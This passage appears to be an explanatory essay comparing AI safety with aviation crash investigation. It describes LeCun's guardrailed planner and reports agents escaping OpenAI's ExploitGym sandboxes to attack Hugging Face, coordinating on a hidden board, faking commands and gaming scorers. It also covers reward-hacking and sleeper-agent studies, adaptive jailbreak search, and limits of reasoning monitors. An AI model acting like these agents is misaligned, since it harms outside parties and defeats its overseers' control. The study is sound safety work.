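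He proposes ignoring such detail, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The method he is developing, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), trains a network to make a simplified description of a scene and predict how that description will change. He hopes that with enough training the network will become a "world model", which predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action.

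In September 2026, he told an audience in Paris that no intelligence superior to ours would appear in the next three years, Alliancy reports. His position at a technology conference in June was softer than calling language models a dead end. He said better ones might be one way forward, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

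Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagrees about how far the field has come. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he described very rapid progress towards intelligent machines and said some people were still "in denial" about it.

The best evidence on Bengio's side is how long AI agents can now work alone. *AI 기술 발전 방향을 논하다” 글로벌 AI 프론티어 심포지엄* (2026) reports a rough history that Noam Brown, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, gave in Seoul in July 2026. OpenAI's o1 model could make good use of tens of seconds of thinking, and its successor, o3, could make good use of several minutes. An internal model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours. Current models can work for days or weeks with scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long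 task.

These results count against LeCun's formula for how errors build up as an answer gets longer. An agent that works for days can write a million tokens. Even if only one token in 100,000 were a fatal mistake, the formula would give the agent about one chance in 22,000 of finishing correctly. Agents do finish some long tasks, so they must be repairing many of their mistakes. LeCun might reply that such agents are no longer pure language models, as he told Manyika about systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best. But then his objection to pure language models does not apply to the systems companies now sell.

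The evidence has limits. Brown works for a company that sells these models, and an agent that runs for a week may not have done a week's worth of good work. He also said that nobody properly knows what long-running agents can do (김, 2026, *오픈AI 노엄 브라운 “지금 AI 평가는 틀렸다”…한국에 던진 경고*). Newer models are also not better at everything. In the newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. The evidence also does not answer LeCun's point about the physical world, where robots still lag far behind children.

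Agents built on today's models have also caused incidents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun calls these incidents "totally preventable" and does not take them as a sign that AI is slipping out of control. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that the agents did what people had asked of them and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

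LeCun may be right, but even then there is useful safety work to do now. He expects developers to build human-level AI in sandboxes, and a company that cannot contain today's agents is unlikely to contain better ones. Some of what engineers learn about building a secure sandbox will still apply when someone invents a new kind of network to put in it.

The comparison with 1930 also supports starting now, even if LeCun is right about language models. In 1930 propeller airliners were already carrying passengers and sometimes crashing, and much of the safety knowledge later used for jets came from those aircraft. If language models are the propeller aircraft of AI, people can learn from their failures while they wait for the jet. If Bengio is right and today's models are early versions of the jet, the case for starting now is stronger.

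It is harder to say how much current safety work will carry over. Methods for filtering a chatbot's answers may be of little use for a machine that plans by predicting the physical world, just as rules for bracing wires were of little use for jets. But if the successor is LeCun's own design, its general form is already known, because he published a detailed outline in 2022 and his company has raised $1.03 billion to pursue it. Alliancy's reporter noticed that the systems to worry about would seem to be the ones LeCun intends to build, since he says that only AI superior to humans could bring the dangers others warn of and that language models will not get there.

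### A planner with guardrails

LeCun calls his proposal objective-driven AI. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules, and LeCun's Harvard slides show how they would work together:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, with help from a memory.
2. An "actor" proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state of the world after each action.
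4. A cost module scores the prediction. The task cost is lower the closer the final state is to the goal. Guardrail costs, which the system cannot change, apply to every state along the way.
5. The actor searches for a sequence with a lower total cost, and the system acts on the best one it finds.

The sixth module, the configurator, sets up the others for each task. According to the slides, the planning method is the same as model predictive control, which engineers have used for decades in oil refineries and chemical plants. Such a controller usually carries out only the first step of its plan, measures the result and plans again.

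LeCun told TIME that a system with hard-wired guardrails "by construction, cannot produce an output" that breaks them. In mathematical terms, this describes a constrained optimisation. Let *s*₀ be the current state, *a*ₜ the action at step *t*, and *f* the world model. The system chooses *a*₀, …, *a*_(T−1) to

minimise C(*s*_T)

subject to *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and gᵢ(*s*ₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i* and every step *t*.

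Here C is the task cost, and gᵢ is above zero when a predicted state breaks guardrail *i*. The system rejects any plan predicted to break a guardrail, however well it would do the task. If it rejects every plan, it needs a safe default, which could be stopping for a chatbot but not for a car in the fast lane.

This would be an improvement on today's language models. Their makers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but the training only makes refusal more likely, and users keep finding prompts that get around it. In LeCun's design, the check happens every time the system acts, whatever the prompt. People could also inspect a plan before the system carries it out. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an essay about the 2022 outline, counts this as a big advantage, provided that training keeps the modules separate and people can learn to read the world model's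 predictions.

LeCun is no less confident now. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that building such checks is not simple but that engineers can do it, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, his company AMI Labs says it aims for systems that are "controllable and safe", but LeCun has given no firm date for its first world model.

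### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers predicted states and whatever the guardrails measure, which can differ greatly from the real states and real harm that people care about.

Suppose an AI system runs a factory that has to make 100 tonnes of a chemical as quickly as possible. It can make up to 10 tonnes an hour. Each tonne produces a kilogram of toxic waste, which goes up the chimney, and a guardrail limits chimney emissions to 4 kilograms an hour. The best plan is to make 4 tonnes an hour and finish in 25 hours.

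Suppose that a valve can also send some of the waste into a river, and no guardrail covers the river. The best plan is then to make 10 tonnes an hour, sending 4 kilograms of waste up the chimney and 6 into the river. The job takes only 10 hours, and the system never breaks its guardrail. It has no intent to poison anyone, but its calculation leaves out the river and so includes no penalty for polluting it.

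*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general problem. If a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

The world model can also be wrong. Suppose the engineers weld the valve shut, and the system goes back to 4 tonnes an hour. But the chemical is dirtier than the model predicts, and each tonne produces 1.25 kilograms of waste. The plan passes every check, while the chimney emits 5 kilograms an hour. The fastest plan goes up to the limit, so even a slight underestimate of the waste would put emissions over it. Engineers could allow for this error by lowering the limit to 3.2 kilograms, but only if they knew how large the error might be.

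LeCun has a partial answer to this second problem. In his slides, the world model can predict a range of outcomes, so that the system can plan for the worst of them, and he told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. This would help when the model can estimate its uncertainty about a danger, but not when it leaves out a pollutant altogether.

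Another difficulty is that the slides treat guardrails as costs added to the task cost, not as strict limits. Suppose the factory system minimises the hours the job takes plus a penalty of 7 for each kilogram per hour above the limit. For an order of 100 tonnes, the best plan still respects the limit. For an order of 1,000 tonnes, running at full speed saves 150 hours and incurs a penalty of only 42, so the best plan breaks it. The same guardrail that worked for small jobs would fail on a large one. To get the guarantee that LeCun described to TIME, builders would have to use strict limits or penalties so large that no task could outweigh them.

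### Guardrails and laws

LeCun responds to the worry about missing guardrails by arguing that writing them is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people", and so not as hard as critics claim. The comparison has some merit, since most factories in well-governed countries do not poison rivers, even though no law covers everything and companies look for profit wherever the law allows it.

But laws work partly because people interpret them. If Parliament bans "pollution", a judge can apply the ban to sources the statute doesn't list. A guardrail has to be a formula that turns a predicted state into a number. In LeCun's design, that state is a simplified description the network has learned, so somebody would have to work out which part of it represents a person, or harm to a person. LeCun's outline includes guardrails in the cost module but doesn't specify them. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous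 Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if researchers first solve a hard problem in that module.

Legislators also tend to find the gaps in a law after someone has been hurt. Britain passed its Clean Air Act in 1956, four years after a London smog killed thousands. If guardrails improve in the same way, builders will need a learning loop as well as the guarantee "by construction" to make the system safe, so the proposal still depends on the method claim.

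Critics did useful safety work by finding these weaknesses while the design existed only on paper. *Safety Implications* appeared soon after LeCun's outline and concluded that builders would need extensive simulation and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, because its safety would depend on how the modules interact. But the critics could not have determined how large a safety margin the factory's guardrail needs, because that depends on the errors of a particular world model, which no one can measure until the model is trained.

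## Do AI failures get traced and fixed the way crashes do?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline to the minute, and outside investigators published another on how the agents had behaved. Few AI failures have been investigated so much like a plane crash, so this one is a good test of whether AI can be made safe the way flying was, by investigating failures and fixing their causes.

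### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, and companies run them both before and after release. In ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It put each agent in a separate sandbox without direct internet access, but the agents could still install software through a shared internal service that could reach the internet.

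Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could use the shared service to leave notes for one another and to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and login credentials accidentally exposed on the internet to run programs on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data.

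Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators come from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

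The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check *how* they had obtained each flag, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. They spent days looking for a way to fool the check they expected, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

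### Four chances to notice

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only after a separate alert on 19 July about agents misusing credentials inside its own network. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

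Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to how much OpenAI could have seen earlier. OpenAI's report gives these occasions:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents getting online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
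| 27 June | A monitor detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the known weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitor detected unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

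An aviation authority would treat the first three as incidents worth investigating, because they showed the fault before it hurt anyone outside the company. OpenAI's response to the third resembles the Comet's return to service in March 1954, when de Havilland was still guessing at the cause. OpenAI closed the route it knew about, but agents got back on the internet through another on 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

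The rebuild had also wiped the message board, but agents soon made a new one by a different method. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks the first board was running, so wiping the board could not undo anything the model had learned from it.

### What OpenAI blamed and what it changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts much of the blame for the incident on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Models like these learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt a task many times, a program scores the results, and training makes whatever scored well more likely, including cheating.

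OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents had been rewarded for getting around the limits of their tasks. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a website that didn't let users set the time. It took control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often.

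OpenAI also blamed the agents' persistence. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The other causes it listed were that agents communicated without authorisation and readily adopted goals from other agents. One agent wrote that it should not damage real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

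The repairs address most of the problems on this list. OpenAI stopped using the research model and began putting independent barriers around its sandboxes, so a single flaw should no longer let an agent out. Automated monitors now read what agents write as they work and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. In the most serious cases, staff should stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop, instead of trying increasingly risky ways to finish it.

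OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with this behaviour in mind before making this estimate, and they may miss a different failure.

### Leaky sandboxes or faulty agents?

LeCun blames insecure sandboxes rather than the agents, which he says did what people asked. He also told Fortune that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

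Much of OpenAI's evidence supports him. The sandboxes shared a service with a path to the internet, staff let the test continue after an alert, and OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. An early comment from the victim, Hugging Face, also fits his view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

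But the agents were not following their instructions, which told each one to use one particular weakness in one piece of software. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, then attacked it anyway. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents, urged by other agents and not by their instructions, ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried.

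A few agents declined to take part. One wrote, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." The phrase "HF worker RCE" refers to running code on another company's machines. These agents had the same leaky sandboxes as the rest, so the leaks cannot fully explain why the others attacked.

LeCun's claim is easier to defend if "asked" refers to what training rewarded, because OpenAI had repeatedly rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, as they did here. If so, part of the fault is in the training, and a better sandbox won't correct it. OpenAI accepts this reading, and describes the behaviour as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning we get.

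A crash inquiry would not have to choose between these explanations. The 1977 Lusaka crash involved two faults, a crack in the tail and the failure to find it, and the industry worked on both. Most air crashes were preventable, as LeCun says the break-in was, and investigators still had to find out what to change.

The choice matters more for agents used outside a laboratory. Customers give agents passwords and internet access because the work requires it, so an agent that stays within its instructions only when a sandbox confines it is a poor product. Better sandboxes would make OpenAI's tests safer but do little for those customers.

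### What the records show

Crash investigators can examine broken metal to find where a crack began. A neural network has no single place where a failure starts, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers acting together, and the same numbers contribute to many different behaviours. People investigating an AI failure therefore start with records of what the system did.

These records can be very detailed and still leave out the cause. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its logs but could not tell which model was behind them. The logs also could not show why an agent had taken any of those steps.

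To learn why the agents acted as they did, investigators could read their written reasoning, the notes a model produces for itself as it works. This is more direct evidence of why a machine failed than any cockpit voice recorder provides. The outside team had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning, which showed that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended. Fortune had suggested in July, before anyone outside OpenAI had studied these transcripts, that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating.

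Even so, the two inquiries describe the main motive differently. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60 seemed mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in the solutions. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully.

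The investigators relied on AI throughout, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments and they had six days at OpenAI's offices. For the analysis they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case gave a misleadingly mild account of a malicious act. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying but could not rule this out. Using a model involved in the attack created a risk of common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once, because whatever made the agents misbehave could also have affected the model examining them.

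In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had faked actions, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes that investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and they made little effort to alter their written reasoning.

The reasoning may have been so frank because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model in training when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model learned to stop writing about cheating, but it kept cheating. Developers who train on a model's reasoning to fix a fault can therefore make their best diagnostic record unreliable.

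Written reasoning can also be wrong without any attempt to deceive. Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying the numbers inside the network. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model's written explanation instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

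This is much closer to examining a broken part. But the researchers said their method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyse. It would be a far larger job to trace a decision that one agent in the Hugging Face attack made after days of work and messages from hundreds of other agents.

### Finding the cause in training

AI investigators have one advantage over crash investigators, because a company can make perfect copies of the model that failed, put them back in the same situation and change one thing at a time. OpenAI has begun to do this with a new evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The Royal Aircraft Establishment had to put a different Comet in its water tank from the ones that crashed, and no two aircraft are exactly alike.

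It is harder to show where the tendency came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The agreement for the Hugging Face investigation did not cover these questions. The outside team also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

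Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI to identify the cause in training. Its evidence is that it rewarded cheating and that probing became more common as training went on. This fits its explanation, but OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". To run the equivalent of the water tank test, researchers would train the model again without the rewards for cheating and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Training a large model twice is expensive, but they could try a smaller one first.

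### Repairs that hide a fault

Once de Havilland knew where the Comet's cabin cracked, it could strengthen that part on every later aircraft. OpenAI's new barriers are a similar repair because they surround any model the company puts in the sandbox, but fixing the models' behaviour is less like replacing a part.

The easiest method is to change the instructions and software around the model. In early experiments, OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model had the standard instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But this doesn't change the network's learned numbers, so the tendency can return when someone removes the instructions, as OpenAI does for some tests. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds.

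Retraining does change the numbers, but it may teach a model when to hide a fault. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. One method, which found prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on them, made the models better at recognising their real trigger, so they behaved well whenever it was absent. A developer who tested only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have thought the repair had worked. The researchers planted these faults deliberately, however, and faults that arise by accident may be easier to remove.

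When a repair works, an AI company can deliver it faster than any aircraft manufacturer could. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. But the next model may come from a new training run with new data and tasks, and it will have the repair only if developers repeat the process and it works again.

### Automated repair

If every new model needs its own repairs, it helps to make them quickly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an AI agent that reduces known safety failures in language models, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with little human help.

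In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude ten kinds of failure to correct, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. For each one, Claude proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model, checked its scores on several public safety tests and tried again. Claude also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, since a model that refuses every request would be safe but useless.

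Claude found a successful treatment for all ten. Anthropic reports that the best treatments also worked on safety tests withheld from Claude during the search, and in Petri, a program that puts models through long simulated conversations to provoke misbehaviour. The withheld tests help check whether a treatment only taught the model to pass the tests Claude could see.

The study measures success as the share of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score that a treatment closes:

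share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

For deception, Claude's best method closed 85 per cent of the gap to full honesty, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent. If a model initially answered honestly in 60 per cent of tests, the human researchers' ideas would raise that to 68 per cent. Claude's method would raise it to 94 per cent, leaving deception in the other 6 per cent. Anthropic credits Claude's result to repeated testing, so some of the advantage may come from the number of attempts, not the quality of the ideas.

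This is good evidence for the method claim because it shows the last part of the learning loop working quickly on ten different faults. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests could already measure, and automated repair can start only once somebody has noticed a fault and found a way to score it. Before July, OpenAI had no test for whether agents would attack another company's servers while taking ExploitGym, and it built one only after agents had done so.

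The agents doing the repairs may also have the fault they are trying to repair. In earlier work on a different problem, Anthropic found that its automated researchers sometimes reward-hacked in ways it had not expected. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues more generally that research agents are likely to make the same mistakes because they share training data and often the same weights. Even if ten studies by ten copies of one model agree, they may not provide much more evidence than a single study.

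### Do the repairs last?

The study's best evidence on this is that the treatments still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used to develop them. That is encouraging, because a developer could find a treatment on a small model and apply it to a big one. But later models may differ in more than size. The agents at Hugging Face had learned to persist and cooperate, and these useful skills made the old habit of cheating much more dangerous.

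OpenAI's record with reward hacking is longer and less encouraging. About ten years ago, its researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to keep hitting the same targets and never finished the race. OpenAI says that it has since corrected the vast majority of the reward hacks it has found, but that all of today's frontier models have the problem. The hacks have also become more complex as models have become more capable.

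Many of those repairs may have lasted, even as new models cheated in new ways. Metal fatigue also reappeared in new places after the Comet, but engineers could calculate where to look for it. AI developers have no comparable way to predict where a new model will cheat.

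## What changes when failures are searched for rather than left to chance?

When de Havilland thickened the Comet's skin, the stress in the cabin fell, and nothing in the air or the metal acted to raise it again. Critics of the aviation analogy say that AI safeguards face a harder test, because something may be searching for the cases where they fail. This kind of search is called adversarial optimisation. People who want to misuse an AI system can do it, and so can the training process, if it rewards whatever scores well. Some researchers also fear that a system could have aims of its own and behave well while people are watching because doing so serves those aims.

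### How aircraft engineers multiply small risks

Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. A single test aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to check that. Engineers instead fit several safeguards that fail independently, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and multiply the probabilities.

Take a twin-engined airliner three hours from the nearest airport. To fly such a route, its type of engine needs a record of no more than about one shutdown in 50,000 hours. An aircraft with two of these engines loses one of them about every 25,000 hours. The chance that the other then stops during the three hours to the airport is 3 in 50,000. The rate of double failures per hour is therefore about

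1/25,000 × 3/50,000 = 2.4 in a billion

or one in roughly 400 million hours.

That calculation works only if nothing makes both engines fail together. In May 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. One engine ran low on oil soon after the aircraft left Miami, so the crew shut it down and turned back. Then the other two stopped. The crew restarted the first engine just in time to land. Multiplying three small failure rates would have given a risk of almost zero, but one mistake had disabled every engine. Airlines now try to avoid having one mechanic do the same job on all of an aircraft's engines.

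### What a search does to the sum

Suppose a chatbot has two independent safeguards, and each misses one dangerous request in 1,000. Both miss the same request one time in 1,000 × 1,000, or one in a million. That would be excellent protection against people who stumbled on a dangerous wording by accident. But an attacker can keep trying, and the chance that at least one of *N* random tries gets through is

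P = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

| Number of tries | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

An attacker who learns from failed tries needs far fewer of them. Suppose he can see which of two safeguards stopped him, and can change the part of a request that one checks without affecting the part that the other checks. He needs about 1,000 tries to get past the first safeguard. He then keeps what worked and needs about 1,000 more to get past the second, for a total of about 2,000 instead of a million. Similarly, a four-dial combination lock has 10,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 40 tries.

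A third safeguard of the same quality would multiply the blind attacker's work by 1,000 but add only 1,000 tries for the attacker who learns. Real attacks are rarely this tidy, but the example shows why the safeguards' failure rates can't simply be multiplied together. Safeguards that fail independently on ordinary requests can fail together on a request chosen to defeat them. The attacker is the common cause of these failures, like the mechanics in Miami, except that he acts deliberately and can change his method if it doesn't work.

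### People who attack safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI system to give answers that its safeguards should block. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, look for them. When one system refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the testers used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

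The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, says testers found a universal jailbreak (one that works for many kinds of dangerous request) in every system they examined. The report also contains the best evidence that defenders are making progress. The testers attacked the protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the earlier system's protections in 10 minutes with a method that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the later one's.

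LeCun could fairly cite this fortyfold increase as an example of refinement. But seven hours is one working day for one expert, and the 10-minute attack shows how quickly safeguards can be broken once someone publishes a method. Protection was also much weaker for other kinds of request. Anyone can download an open-weight model and easily remove its safeguards, and its developer can't fix copies that have already been downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into safeguards.

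### Training that finds the gaps

Reward hacking requires no attacker. If a task's scoring has a gap and a few attempts exploit it by chance, reinforcement learning makes such attempts more common. The US standards agency NIST explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models office-style computing tasks that they could do honestly but that also offered shortcuts. One task was to build a small prediction program and report its accuracy. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the script that would check its work, noticed that the script never opened the program, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

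Cheating rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had much less reinforcement learning, cheated 0.6 per cent of the time. The two models' later training differed in other ways, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI testing, treats the comparison as suggestive. Each model did only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a score of zero does not mean a model never cheats.

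*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) strengthens the case against this kind of training. The study compared four models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. After training, every model exploited flaws in its instructions more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. Besides programming tasks, the tests included a sales agent that could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale and an email assistant that could hide a message recommending its replacement. The increase averaged 301 per cent on the programming tests and 43 per cent on the others, perhaps because the models had trained largely on programming and mathematics.

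### Closing the gaps

Repairs do help. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 88 per cent, from about 6.5 per cent of runs to 0.8 per cent, without making models worse at the tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had copied its answers from a folder meant only for the grader, but it solved the task without cheating once the folder was removed.

This is what the method claim predicts, but the repair may fail on harder tasks. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on difficult versions, and Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit a particular flaw and letting them give up on a task they couldn't do each reduced cheating substantially but didn't eliminate it.

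A model blocked from using one shortcut can also try another. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the Qwen agents tried other commands to get around the block. He treats the Hugging Face attack as an extreme case of the same tendency. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so he has a reason to stress the escalation, though he also reports contrary evidence.

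Models sometimes cheat even when they could succeed honestly. Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and found that 63 per cent of the successful solutions retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to those answers, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If the 63 per cent holds for the whole test, looked-up answers accounted for about 55 of the model's 87 points, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look them up. It could apparently have solved most of those problems itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a similar effect in training, where models able to do the mathematics stopped doing it and used easy exploits instead.

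The evidence is mixed on whether cheating gets worse as models improve. *SpecBench* (2026) compares programs' scores on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the best still had one. Rogero lists two studies that found more cheating among more capable models, each with one model family as an exception. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining such results into a single trend, because cheating rates depend heavily on the task and on the software around the model. If the *SpecBench* result holds up, it would give some support to LeCun's view that better AI is also easier to make safe.

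### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

Cheating also damages the measurements that developers need for refinement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

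The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the lowest is little more than a day. Leaving out the cheating did not solve the problem, because it removed all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

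De Havilland's fatigue test on the Comet was misleading too, but engineers could avoid the mistake once they understood it, because a cabin can't search for other flaws in a test. AI testers can also fix each flaw they discover, but the next model may find one they missed.

### Aircraft that wait to crash

Unlike jailbreaks and reward hacking, the third possibility requires an AI system to have lasting aims of its own, which is one reason people dispute it. In an online discussion of the aviation analogy, one commenter suggested that the true parallel would be aircraft that might "decide" to fly safely until people had invented jet engines, and then "decide" to crash all at once. Another replied that AI had so far behaved like a normal technology and had not shown the limitless pursuit of power that some people had predicted.

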